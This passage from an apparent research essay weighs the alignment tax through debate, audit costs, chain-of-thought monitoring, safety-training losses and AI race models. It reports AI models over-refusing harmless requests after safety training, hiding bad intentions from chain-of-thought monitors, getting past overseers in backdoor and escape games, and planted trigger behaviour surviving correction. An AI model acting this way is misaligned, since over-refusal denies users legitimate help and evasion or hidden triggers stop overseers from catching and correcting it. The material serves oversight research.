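Debate also assumes that the two models have equal ability and that one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, questioned these assumptions and designed protocols in which a single model convinces the judge. The protocols work when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The judge can then check a random sample. If the result survives mistakes in 1% of judgements, one protocol needs 100 checks times a constant factor, however large the task is. That protocol is secure only against a model with limited computing power.

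No such protocol can cover every task. If the result depends on every human judgement being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggested making tasks more tolerant of mistakes by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces the work of checking but adds more human judgements to the task.

The largest practical cost of debate may be getting models to do it well. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael expected training by debate to be feasible but thought it might need a lot more human labour and computing power. He was also unsure how training should choose between two wrong answers. Organisations with large resources might be best placed to attempt this kind of training.

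### Oversight in training and in use

Oversight during training adds no cost per decision once the system is in use, provided the developers can rely on what the system has learned. This is true of amplification with imitation, but only partly true of doubly-efficient debate. That method is designed for people to judge disputes during training, but the two models would still debate in use, and the user would trust the answer unless the opponent pointed out a flaw. Human labour would therefore end with training, while much of the computing cost would continue.

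The cost of run-time oversight depends on how many decisions the owners audit. If they audit a fraction *f* of decisions, and each audit costs *k* times as much as the decision, the overhead is *f* × *k*. If they audit 1% of decisions at 20 times their cost, the overhead is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, or 20%.

| Cost of an audit (*k*) | 0.1% audited | 1% audited | 10% audited | All audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
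| 0.2 (a quick check) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| 6 (one level of splitting) | 0.6% | 6% | 60% | 600% |
| 20 | 2% | 20% | 200% | 2,000% |
| 781 (the full tree) | 78% | 781% | 7,810% | 78,100% |

The required *f* depends on the purpose of the audit. Suppose one decision in 1,000 involves a refund trick, and the owners want a 95% chance of finding at least one example. They need to audit about 3,000 randomly chosen decisions, whether the system makes a million a year or a billion. If an audit costs 20 times as much as a decision, this adds 6% to the cost of a million decisions and 0.006% to the cost of a billion. The cost of oversight can therefore grow more slowly than the number of decisions when the aim is to find a common fault and train it away, as long as the auditor recognises the fault when it sees one.

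Stopping a bad decision before it takes effect is more expensive. A random audit of 1% of decisions lets 99% of the bad ones through, which may be tolerable for refunds but not for a transfer of all the company's money. The owners could run a cheap check on every decision and send only suspicious ones for a full audit. If the cheap check adds 2% to the cost of each decision, and 1% of decisions go on to an audit that costs 20 times as much as the decision itself, oversight adds 22% in total. This works only if the cheap check catches the dangerous cases. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a run-time protocol with formal guarantees for AI systems that carry out a sequence of actions.

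### Waiting time and human hours

The audit formula leaves out delay. If each call takes two seconds, 781 calls in a row take 26 minutes. With enough computers, all the calls on one level can run at once, but the lower levels still have to wait for the upper ones to split the question. Five levels therefore take at least ten seconds, however many computers are used, and longer once the answers have to be passed back up. In a debate, too, each side has to wait for the other's last message before replying. A ten-second delay hardly matters when the grocery chain chooses a site for a warehouse, but it may be too long for a system that trades on a commodity exchange.

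Human checks take longer, and they become a larger part of the tax as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a decision costs $1 in computing, and the owners audit 1% of decisions. Each audit uses $20 of computing and six minutes of work by someone who earns $30 an hour, which costs $3. Averaged over all decisions, audits add 20 cents of computing and 3 cents of human work per decision, an overhead of 23%. If the price of computing falls by 90%, the decision costs 10 cents and the computing for audits 2 cents, but the human work still costs 3 cents, so the overhead rises to 50%.

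At a million decisions a year, these audits take 1,000 hours. At 100 million, they take 100,000 hours, roughly the working time of 50 to 60 full-time employees. Even a firm that can afford to pay these employees needs time to recruit and train them, so human review may become the bottleneck well before computing costs do. The firm can avoid this only by auditing a smaller share of decisions or leaving more of each audit to AI.

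### When the system outgrows its overseer

Leaving audits to AI raises the question of how able the auditor has to be. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. They measured ability in Elo points, as in chess, and took each model's general ability from a public ranking based on users' preferences. A player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games for every one it loses.

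The researchers used the results to estimate how well an overseer would do against a system 400 points above it in general ability. They allowed for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
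| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The effect of ability was more encouraging. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained no advantage, although on another set ability made little difference to either side. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. More capable attackers were better at producing a working backdoor, but no better at hiding one.

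Nested oversight works only if every step succeeds, so four steps that each have a 90% chance of success have a 66% chance overall. Extra steps can still help, because each overseer then faces a smaller gap in ability. But Engels and colleagues found that a single step was best where the attacker had the advantage even at equal ability. A developer would then gain nothing by paying for intermediate overseers.

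These rates come from curves fitted to simple games, and the researchers told the models to deceive instead of training them to. They also varied the models' ability but not the overseer's budget, so the results don't show how much accuracy a firm could buy by spending more on each audit. The results are still some evidence against the idea that a small, cheap model can oversee a much larger one.

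### Why a weak overseer may be no bargain

Christiano had a further reason to want a competitive overseer that would apply even if there were only one AI project. He gave it in *The “AI Debate” Debate*, an online discussion that began with another researcher's worry that debaters might try to take over the world to win. That researcher thought that if debate could be made safe from this, people could try it out and adjust it until it gave useful answers. Christiano replied that a method like debate is unlikely to be safe unless it is also roughly competitive.

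In Christiano's account, developers use honest answers from AI to notice and correct misbehavior in the system they are training. If those answers fall far short of what the system can work out for itself, the overseer can't follow what it is doing. Training may then settle on a system that exploits the overseer, and the developers are hardly better off than a person trying to supervise a much smarter AI directly. They could hold the system back so that it never overpowers the overseer, but Christiano didn't see how to keep this stable.

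The other researcher correctly objected that an overseer can match the system it oversees even if neither matches a rival's AI. For example, a developer with a long lead could train a modest system under an equally modest overseer. The researcher also thought that people might design AI that isn't inclined to treachery even where an overseer would miss it, for example by rewarding a system only for messages that help people make better predictions. Christiano granted that developers who avoided machine learning wouldn't need a competitive overseer, but he asked what other approaches there were. Neither had an experiment to settle the matter.

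If Christiano is right, *k* in the audit formula has a lower limit. The grocery chain's supplier could use a small model as the auditor and cut the cost of an audit from 20 times the cost of a decision to 0.2 times. The overhead of auditing 1% of decisions would then fall from 20% to 0.2%. But the auditor has to improve whenever the manager does. If it falls too far behind, the supplier will train the next manager on the mistakes the auditor misses.

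## How large is the alignment tax in today's systems?

Evidence on the alignment tax of amplification and debate comes mostly from proofs and toy tasks. Researchers have measured the tax of simpler alignment methods on real language models, usually by testing a model before and after safety training. The results range from a two-thirds drop in a model's reasoning score to a small gain.

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. Training on human feedback made it worse than GPT-3 at some public language tests. The team greatly reduced this loss by mixing in more training on the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from (Canale, 2026, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*). All this training took little computing power compared with training GPT-3.

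*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work by Lin and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, such as those from before and after the training. Merging still left a slight loss of skill.

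Both remedies suggest that the new training had overwritten the model's old abilities, as any other training might have done. If so, much of this early tax came from a crude training method, and better methods could lower it without reducing alignment.

### Reasoning models that learn to refuse

Losses were larger in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. It tested two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning before the safe answer. The reasoning score is the average across three tests of mathematics and graduate-level science, and the harmful score is the share of 1,000 test prompts that drew a harmful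 answer.

| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals made the model almost harmless but erased more than all of its gains from reasoning training. The refusal training took about ten minutes on eight graphics processors, and the SafeChain version took about fifteen. In Leike's terms, the development tax was close to zero and the performance tax was very large, so a firm that looked only at its computing bill would have missed the performance tax.

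Models that lost a lot of capability didn't always become safer either. On a second reasoning model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the science score from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a third, made by DeepSeek, the same examples lowered the score by only one point. Huang and colleagues noticed that SafeChain's examples came from another DeepSeek model, and guessed that safety examples do less damage if they resemble what the model would have written itself.

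Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this guess in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before the safety training, they had the model rephrase each example, and they kept the original wording wherever the rephrasing went wrong. They used a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, with 7 billion parameters and an average reasoning score of 57.8%. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal reduced the score to 18.5%. With the rephrased examples, it fell only to 48.7%, and the share of safe answers was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% after ordinary training.

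The method recovered 21 points on another set of safety examples but only 3 on a third, and even the best version stayed 9 points below the original model. The further the examples were from the model's own way of writing, the more reasoning ability it lost. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that much of the loss in the earlier experiments may have brought very little benefit.

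The strongest claim so far is from November 2026. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, say that their method effectively eliminates the tax. It trains a model on safety and reasoning problems together. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters in some direction. Let *g*ₛ be the direction that improves safety and *g*ᵣ the direction that improves reasoning. If their inner product ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ is negative, the safety step undoes some reasoning, and the method removes the part that conflicts:

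*g̃*ₛ = *g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with *g*ₛ = (3, −2) and *g*ᵣ = (0, 1). The inner product is −2, so the corrected safety step is (3, 0), which drops the movement that hurt reasoning and keeps the rest. The guarantee is exact only for infinitely small steps. For real steps, the proof limits the remaining damage to an amount that grows with the square of the step size. The correction also protects only the abilities needed for the reasoning problems in the training data.

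Average capability scores changed little, going from 45.9% to 47.4% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 64.8% at 7 billion and from 73.4% to 73.8% at 14 billion. Scores on individual tests changed more. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on one coding test. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on a broad test of knowledge.

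Part of the alignment tax was wrongly refused work. Sun and colleagues tested models on three sets of harmless requests, including many that look like harmful ones. On average, the original model refused 4.7% of them, the aligned model refused 22.3%, and a version aligned without special training against wrongful refusals refused 47.7%. The requests are meant to provoke mistakes, so the rate in ordinary business would be much lower. Still, an AI grocery manager that won't explain how to kill mice in a warehouse has lost an ability, even if it is as good at mathematics as before.

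Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* includes the loss in its definition of the alignment tax, stating that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, points out that the studies measure different things under different conditions, and argues for measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming a loss. The second view fits the results better. The same model lost either 39 points or 9 depending on who had phrased the examples, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed loss from safety training.

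Another problem with using these figures for the alignment tax is that all of these experiments teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which protects against misuse. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, also target misuse. They use extra computing and wrongly refuse some requests, but they could work perfectly beside an AI manager that raised profits by hiding the refund button. Their overhead may show how little a safeguard can require, but it is a poor guide to what is needed for a system that tries to do what its owner wants.

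*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer, because it tries to change how a model is disposed to behave. The method adds synthetic text to the data the model first learns from and needs no new algorithm. It appears to have a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper counts the difficulty of adopting a method as part of the tax, along with lost capability, because developers are more likely to use a method that fits into the training they already do.

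### Paying for reasoning that people can check

Run-time oversight works better when the overseer can see a system's reasoning as well as its actions. If the AI manager's chain of thought contains a plan to make refunds hard to find, a monitor can catch it before it shows up as higher profit. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep reasoning readable, and has applied it to two different sacrifices.

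In March 2025, *CoT Monitoring* applied the idea of an alignment tax to a training method that developers might have to give up. Developers can reward a model for reasoning that a monitor approves of, but under strong pressure, models learn to keep bad intentions out of their reasoning while still misbehaving. The paper therefore suggested that developers may have to avoid putting this pressure on the chain of thought. The tax is whatever improvement the extra pressure would have brought.

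In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues gave the term a meaning that is easier to measure. They built 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on an impossible coding task. The score is the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

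The researchers trained a series of models, the largest of which took roughly 100 times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest, and let each one reason briefly or at length. A small model that reasons at length can match a large model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing in total. A firm can also accept slightly lower ability than the large model's in exchange for a system that is much easier to monitor.

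For example, suppose a large AI manager writes 200 words of reasoning about a supplier's offer, at 1 cent per 100 words. A small one needs 3,000 words to do as well, at 0.2 cents per 100. With the small manager, the decision costs 6 cents instead of 2, a tax of 200%, and the overseer has 3,000 words to examine instead of 200. The small manager may also take longer to answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the research, notes that the comparison leaves out waiting time, which may matter when firms choose which system to deploy.

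That summary gives no single figure for the tax, which would depend on which two models a firm compares. The team trained each model in the series only once, and measured ability on mathematics, science and coding, which were close to what the models had trained on. The direction of the result still matters in a competitive economy, because a firm that wants fast, cheap decisions will use short reasoning, and monitors did poorly when the reasoning was short or when they were given only actions and final answers.

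A firm could lower the cost of oversight by asking a model follow-up questions only about the decisions it wants to inspect. Guan and colleagues asked models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, and monitoring improved when the monitor was given the reasoning behind their answers. A weak monitor also got better at judging a strong model when the monitor used more computing, and it improved faster if it could read the strong model's chain of thought. These results came from a small number of question formats.

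Some readable reasoning seems to come without extra effort. Over two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined smaller open models and found no reliable link between ability and monitorability. In one model, the two rose together on mathematics, while in another they moved in opposite directions. A version of the first model trained to follow instructions was highly monitorable but performed substantially worse. More capable models will therefore not necessarily be easier to read, and a developer that wants readable reasoning may have to accept worse performance.

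OpenAI has since published data and code for these evaluations, so other developers can now report the same scores. It has also added the results to the safety documents for its models from o3 to GPT-5.4. The scores measure how readable each model is, but not how much OpenAI could have saved with a less readable one.

### Does the cost grow faster than the model?

All the figures so far are for particular models, while Christiano's test is about how the cost changes as models grow. Canale tried to measure this directly. He defines the alignment burden as the amount of some resource that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target, and assumes that it follows a power law for each kind of fault *r*:

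*B*ᵣ(*N*) = *a*ᵣ*N*^*α*ᵣ

Here *N* measures the model's capability, usually by its number of parameters, and *a*ᵣ sets the starting level. If developers' budgets grow in proportion to *N*, the burden is sublinear, meaning it takes a shrinking share of the budget, when the exponent *α*ᵣ is below 1. With an exponent of 0.6, for example, a model ten times as large needs 10^−0.4, or about 40%, of the original share. With an exponent of 1.2, the share grows by nearly 60%.

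Canale preregistered his studies, publishing his method and decision rule before looking at the results. The first used existing data on Pythia, a family of open language models. Other researchers had trained eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, to recognise spam and to resist inputs altered to fool them. The computing needed to cut the attackers' success rate to 10% grew as *N*^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.78). As a share of the computing used in pretraining, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

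However, the smaller models had gone through more rounds of a slower training schedule, which may have overstated how much training they needed and made the exponent look better than it was. With a weaker kind of training, no model of any size reached the target, so the exponent depends on the training method as much as on the fault being corrected.

For the second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models himself, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe for every size. He trained a small add-on for each model until the model's error rate met the target, and accepted the result only if its general knowledge score dropped by no more than two points. He classified a burden as growing more slowly than the model if the whole interval for its exponent was below 0.9, and faster if the whole interval was above 1.1.

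| Fault to correct | Target | Exponent (interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | At most 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Slower than the model |
| Choosing risky aims, such as seeking power | At most 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Slower than the model |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |
| Planted hidden behaviour, known trigger | At most 10% | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | Undetermined |
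| Planted hidden behaviour, unknown trigger | At most 10% | No estimate | Undetermined |

The first two rows are the best measured support for Christiano's guess that the overhead is sublinear, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Before any correction, the largest models chose false answers only 12% of the time, compared with 53% for the smallest, so they had little left to fix. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the data could no longer determine whether the overhead was sublinear.

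The exponents also rise with model size. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, they were 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky aims, and rough estimates at 72 billion were close to 1. Most of the advantage therefore comes from comparing small models with very small ones. A replication on the Qwen3 family again put both faults in the slower group, but the result for risky aims depended on the smallest model.

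A fault can become more common and still be cheap to correct. Before training, agreement with the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, yet the larger models did not need more examples to lose the habit. (Two additional runs at 72 billion parameters lowered the exponent for this fault to 0.83, still undetermined.)

The most worrying result for oversight concerns planted behaviour. Canale trained models to give a hostile reply whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. If the person correcting the model knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. Otherwise, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five sizes tested. Knowing the trigger made more difference than any change in model size. But the behaviour was stored in a separate part of the model that the safety training couldn't edit, so a fault that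 arose naturally might be easier to remove.

Measurements of small models may also understate how fast the total cost grows. Suppose that, for a model of size *N*, correcting one fault costs 100*N*^0.5 and correcting another costs *N*^1.2. At *N* = 1, the first costs 100 times as much as the second, and someone who measures only small models will find an exponent near 0.5. At *N* = 1,000, the costs are about 3,200 and 4,000. At *N* = 1 million, they are 100,000 and nearly 16 million, and the total grows almost as *N*^1.2. Canale proves that the largest exponent always ends up determining how fast the total grows, provided that the total is the sum of the separate costs.

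In practice, the costs of separate corrections may not simply add up, because training against one fault can partly correct another. Training against false answers also reduced risky choices by 16 percentage points on average, and training against risky choices reduced false answers by 14 points.

His measure of the burden counts only the computing used for corrective training. It excludes checking the results, which took 45–71% of total processor time for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and finding the faults to correct. Amplified oversight consists mostly of finding faults, so these exponents leave out the work that matters most for the proxy-optimising economy.

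### Evidence for a negative tax

Some alignment adds more value to a system than it takes away. People who compared answers from InstructGPT and GPT-3 preferred InstructGPT's, even though it scored lower than GPT-3 on some tests. Customers mostly want a system that does what they ask, which standard tests of GPT-3 didn't measure.

Some evidence also shows gains on the tests themselves. Canale's survey of earlier work includes a 2022 Anthropic study in which training on human feedback made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters somewhat less capable, but improved the results of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on tests without worked examples. This is the clearest sign that the same method can harm performance in small models and improve it in larger ones, though the study covers only a few sizes in one family of models.

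In OpenAI's experiments in *CoT Monitoring*, adding a monitor's judgement to the training reward made agents both more capable and better aligned, as long as the optimization pressure stayed low. This is direct evidence that oversight during training can pay for itself. An agent that cheats on a test of its code has not written working code, so a developer who wants working code benefits from catching the cheating. The developer lacks this incentive if customers pay for the appearance of success, as investors do in Christiano's scenario.

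Other reported gains are less certain. *SafeChain* reported that training on its examples improved reasoning on some tests, but when Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on a sample of the same data, its scores fell on all three of their reasoning tests. In *SAVeR²*, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 1.5 points on average, but one of its five tests was a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where a single extra correct answer adds more than 3 points to that test's score. The model had also received extra training in reasoning, which could explain a gain by itself.

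### Work that people can judge, and rivals that nobody built

Nearly all these measurements come from work that people or programs can already check. A mathematics problem has a right answer, and a person can see whether a model has refused to help with a crime. Canale scored his models on questions with two possible answers. None of the experiments measures how much effort it takes to find out whether a year's profits came from good management, or whether an AI adviser has left an investor with less real influence than the accounts suggest. Where the right answer is unknown, developers need the assisted judgement that Leike expected, and an easy correction doesn't help until somebody has found the fault.

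The baseline is also usually wrong for a question about competition, because researchers rarely build the best unaligned alternative. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score minus its score after safety training. This isolates the effect of the safety training. But a rival that skipped safety training would improve on the pretrained model, spending the time and money it saved on whatever its customers pay for.

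Sun and colleagues recognise the difference in their mathematics, where they define each step's tax as the loss compared with a step that trains only reasoning. Their results, however, compare the finished model with the one they started from. At 14 billion parameters, the aligned model scored 73.8% and the original 73.4%, so the published tax is zero. If a rival had used the same computing power to train only reasoning and reached 76%, a firm choosing between the two systems would face a tax of 2.2 points.

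## How big a cost can competitors bear before they are driven to drop oversight?

An alignment tax of 2.2 points on a reasoning test might ruin one firm and make no difference to another, depending on how firms in their markets lose customers to rivals. A grocery chain with an expensive AI manager usually loses customers over years, but an AI laboratory that launches late may find a rival has already taken most of the market.

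### Competing for market share

Suppose rivals without oversight grow at a steady rate *g* for *y* years, which multiplies their size by *G* = e^(*gy*). If oversight cuts a firm's growth rate by a fraction *t*, the firm's size is multiplied by e^((1−*t*)*gy*) = *G*^(1−*t*). Its size relative to its rivals is therefore multiplied by *G*^(1−*t*)/*G* = *G*^(−*t*).

| Cut in growth rate (*t*) | Rivals double | Rivals grow 100-fold | Rivals grow 10,000-fold |
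|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

A firm that wants to keep at least half its relative size through 10,000-fold growth can bear a *t* of about 7.5%. That growth takes about 312 years at 3% a year, but only 35 years at 30%. If AI makes the whole economy grow faster, the same tax therefore reduces the firm's relative size sooner.

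In the formula, *t* is the fraction of growth lost to oversight, which can be much larger than the fraction that oversight adds to costs. Suppose the grocery chain makes 3 cents of profit on each dollar of sales and grows by reinvesting it. Checks that cost 0.3 cents per dollar of sales raise its costs by about 0.3% but take a tenth of its profit, so *t* is 10%. A software firm that makes 30 cents of profit per dollar could spend 3 cents on checks and lose the same fraction of its growth.

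But a large tax on computing may add little to a business's total costs. If the unchecked AI manager uses computing worth 0.1% of sales, a 140% tax on that computing costs the chain 0.14 cents per dollar of sales, and *t* is a little under 5%. This assumes rivals spend their savings on growth. If they cut prices instead, the careful chain has to match the cuts out of its 3 cents and may have nothing left to reinvest.

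Christiano used a similar calculation in an online discussion to argue that people who care only about acquiring more resources would outcompete everyone else very slowly. If the average savings rate is 99% and his own is 95%, he wrote, his share of the world will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the simple formula gives a smaller fall of about 31%, because *t* is 1 − 95/99, or about 4%, and 10,000^(−0.04) is about 0.69.

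Christiano didn't show his calculation, but at least two assumptions would each produce his figure. One is that some saving only replaces things that wear out. If replacement takes 46% of everyone's income, saving adds 53% of income to the average person's wealth and 49% to Christiano's. The gap is still four points, but *t* is now 7.5%, and his share halves. Another is that people save a fraction of all their wealth, not just of their income, and do so in rounds. Each round then multiplies his share by 95/99, which halves it after 17 rounds. The economy grows 10,000-fold over those rounds if it grows by about 72% in each.

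The loss is slow under any of these assumptions. Christiano added that taxes typically transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. So firms that compete gradually seem able to bear an alignment tax of a few per cent of growth for a long time. The calculation doesn't apply to a firm that can lose nearly everything by coming second.

### When the first to finish wins

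*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

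Suppose two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* = 0.5, so the team gains 0.005. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to fail, so it loses 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change, and the risk of disaster is 50%. At full safety, the same cut would bring a gain of 0.01 and a loss of only 0.005, so two teams that began with every precaution would both start cutting.

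With *n* teams in this position, the safety level settles at *μ*/(*en*) or 1, whichever is lower. Full safety takes one point off a team's score, so the alignment tax can be measured as 1/*μ*, the share of the whole capability range that a team gives up. Teams choose full safety only if this tax is at most 1/(*en*). When *e* = 1, two teams will give up to half of the range for full safety, while five will give up to a fifth.

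Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. These are the risks of disaster with *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information about capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and so will a leader that sees a rival close behind. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.2 over a bitter rival (*e* = 1), its safety level is only 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster. If it were more careful, the rival would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. Under Hubinger's similar test of training competitiveness, a careful team may use up part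 of its lead, but here the leader uses up all of it. With *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety level could be twice its lead, because the rival would rather lose to a safe AI than win with a dangerous one.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

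Each team in this model chooses once, so none can slow down in response to a rival that does. The numbers also come from assumed values of *μ* and *e*, which nobody has measured for real laboratories. The useful result is that the bearable tax shrinks as rivals multiply or become more hostile, or as the leader's advantage narrows.

### More firms on limited budgets

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed,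 so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. In an invented example, a safe AGI is worth $10 billion to its maker, the chance of catastrophe is 40%, and a catastrophe costs every firm $30 billion, whoever causes it. The expected value of building AGI is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, a loss of $6 billion. If nobody built it, nobody would lose anything. But if two rivals are going ahead regardless, a firm that stays out expects to lose $12 billion. If it joins as one of three equal competitors, it gains a one-third chance of a prize worth 0.6 × 10, or $2 billion on average. That reduces its expected loss to $10 billion, so it joins, and the others do too. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda likewise says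 that firms race because others are racing and a catastrophe would reach them anyway.

The critical number also determines whether extra money makes AGI safer or more dangerous. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because each firm has more to spend on precautions, but with many firms it makes AGI more dangerous. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidizing only the careful firms doesn't reliably improve safety unless those firms are much more concerned about safety than their competitors.

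Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that if one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors will slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories racing under a shared danger. In that model, however, a small act of restraint slows rivals only if the winner's prize, divided by the value each laboratory keeps whoever wins, exceeds *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of laboratories. Below that threshold, the rivals speed up. With two laboratories the threshold is 0, so the rival always slows. It rises to 3 with three laboratories and 15 with five.

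Even the effect of the number of competitors depends on the model. *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) analyses a contest in which all players end up at the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. Adding players to that contest reduces recklessness. In most of these models, merging laboratories makes oversight easier to sustain, but Polborn's result is a reason not to assume that it always does.

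### Does a worse disaster hold firms back?

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes a disaster harms all firms equally. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that firms don't become more careful as this shared harm grows.

Tan considers two players, each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The system has a value *V*, costs *I* to deploy and is safe with probability *π*. If it isn't safe, each player loses *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of the value:

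Leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower's payoff = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both payoffs, so it drops out when a player compares them. A player prefers to lead when *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however bad the disaster would be. But leading has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region".

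With *I* = 10, *π* = 0.8, *D* = 100 and no reward for the follower, players deploy once *V* exceeds 12.5, even though deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. At *V* = 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so both want to lead. If the disaster did ten times as much damage, deployment would have a positive expected value only above 262.5, but players would still deploy once *V* exceeded 12.5.

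A player who trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. With the other numbers unchanged, deploying first reduces its expected loss from a disaster by 10, which exactly offsets the cost of deployment. It would then prefer deploying first to letting its rival do so, even if its system were worth almost nothing.

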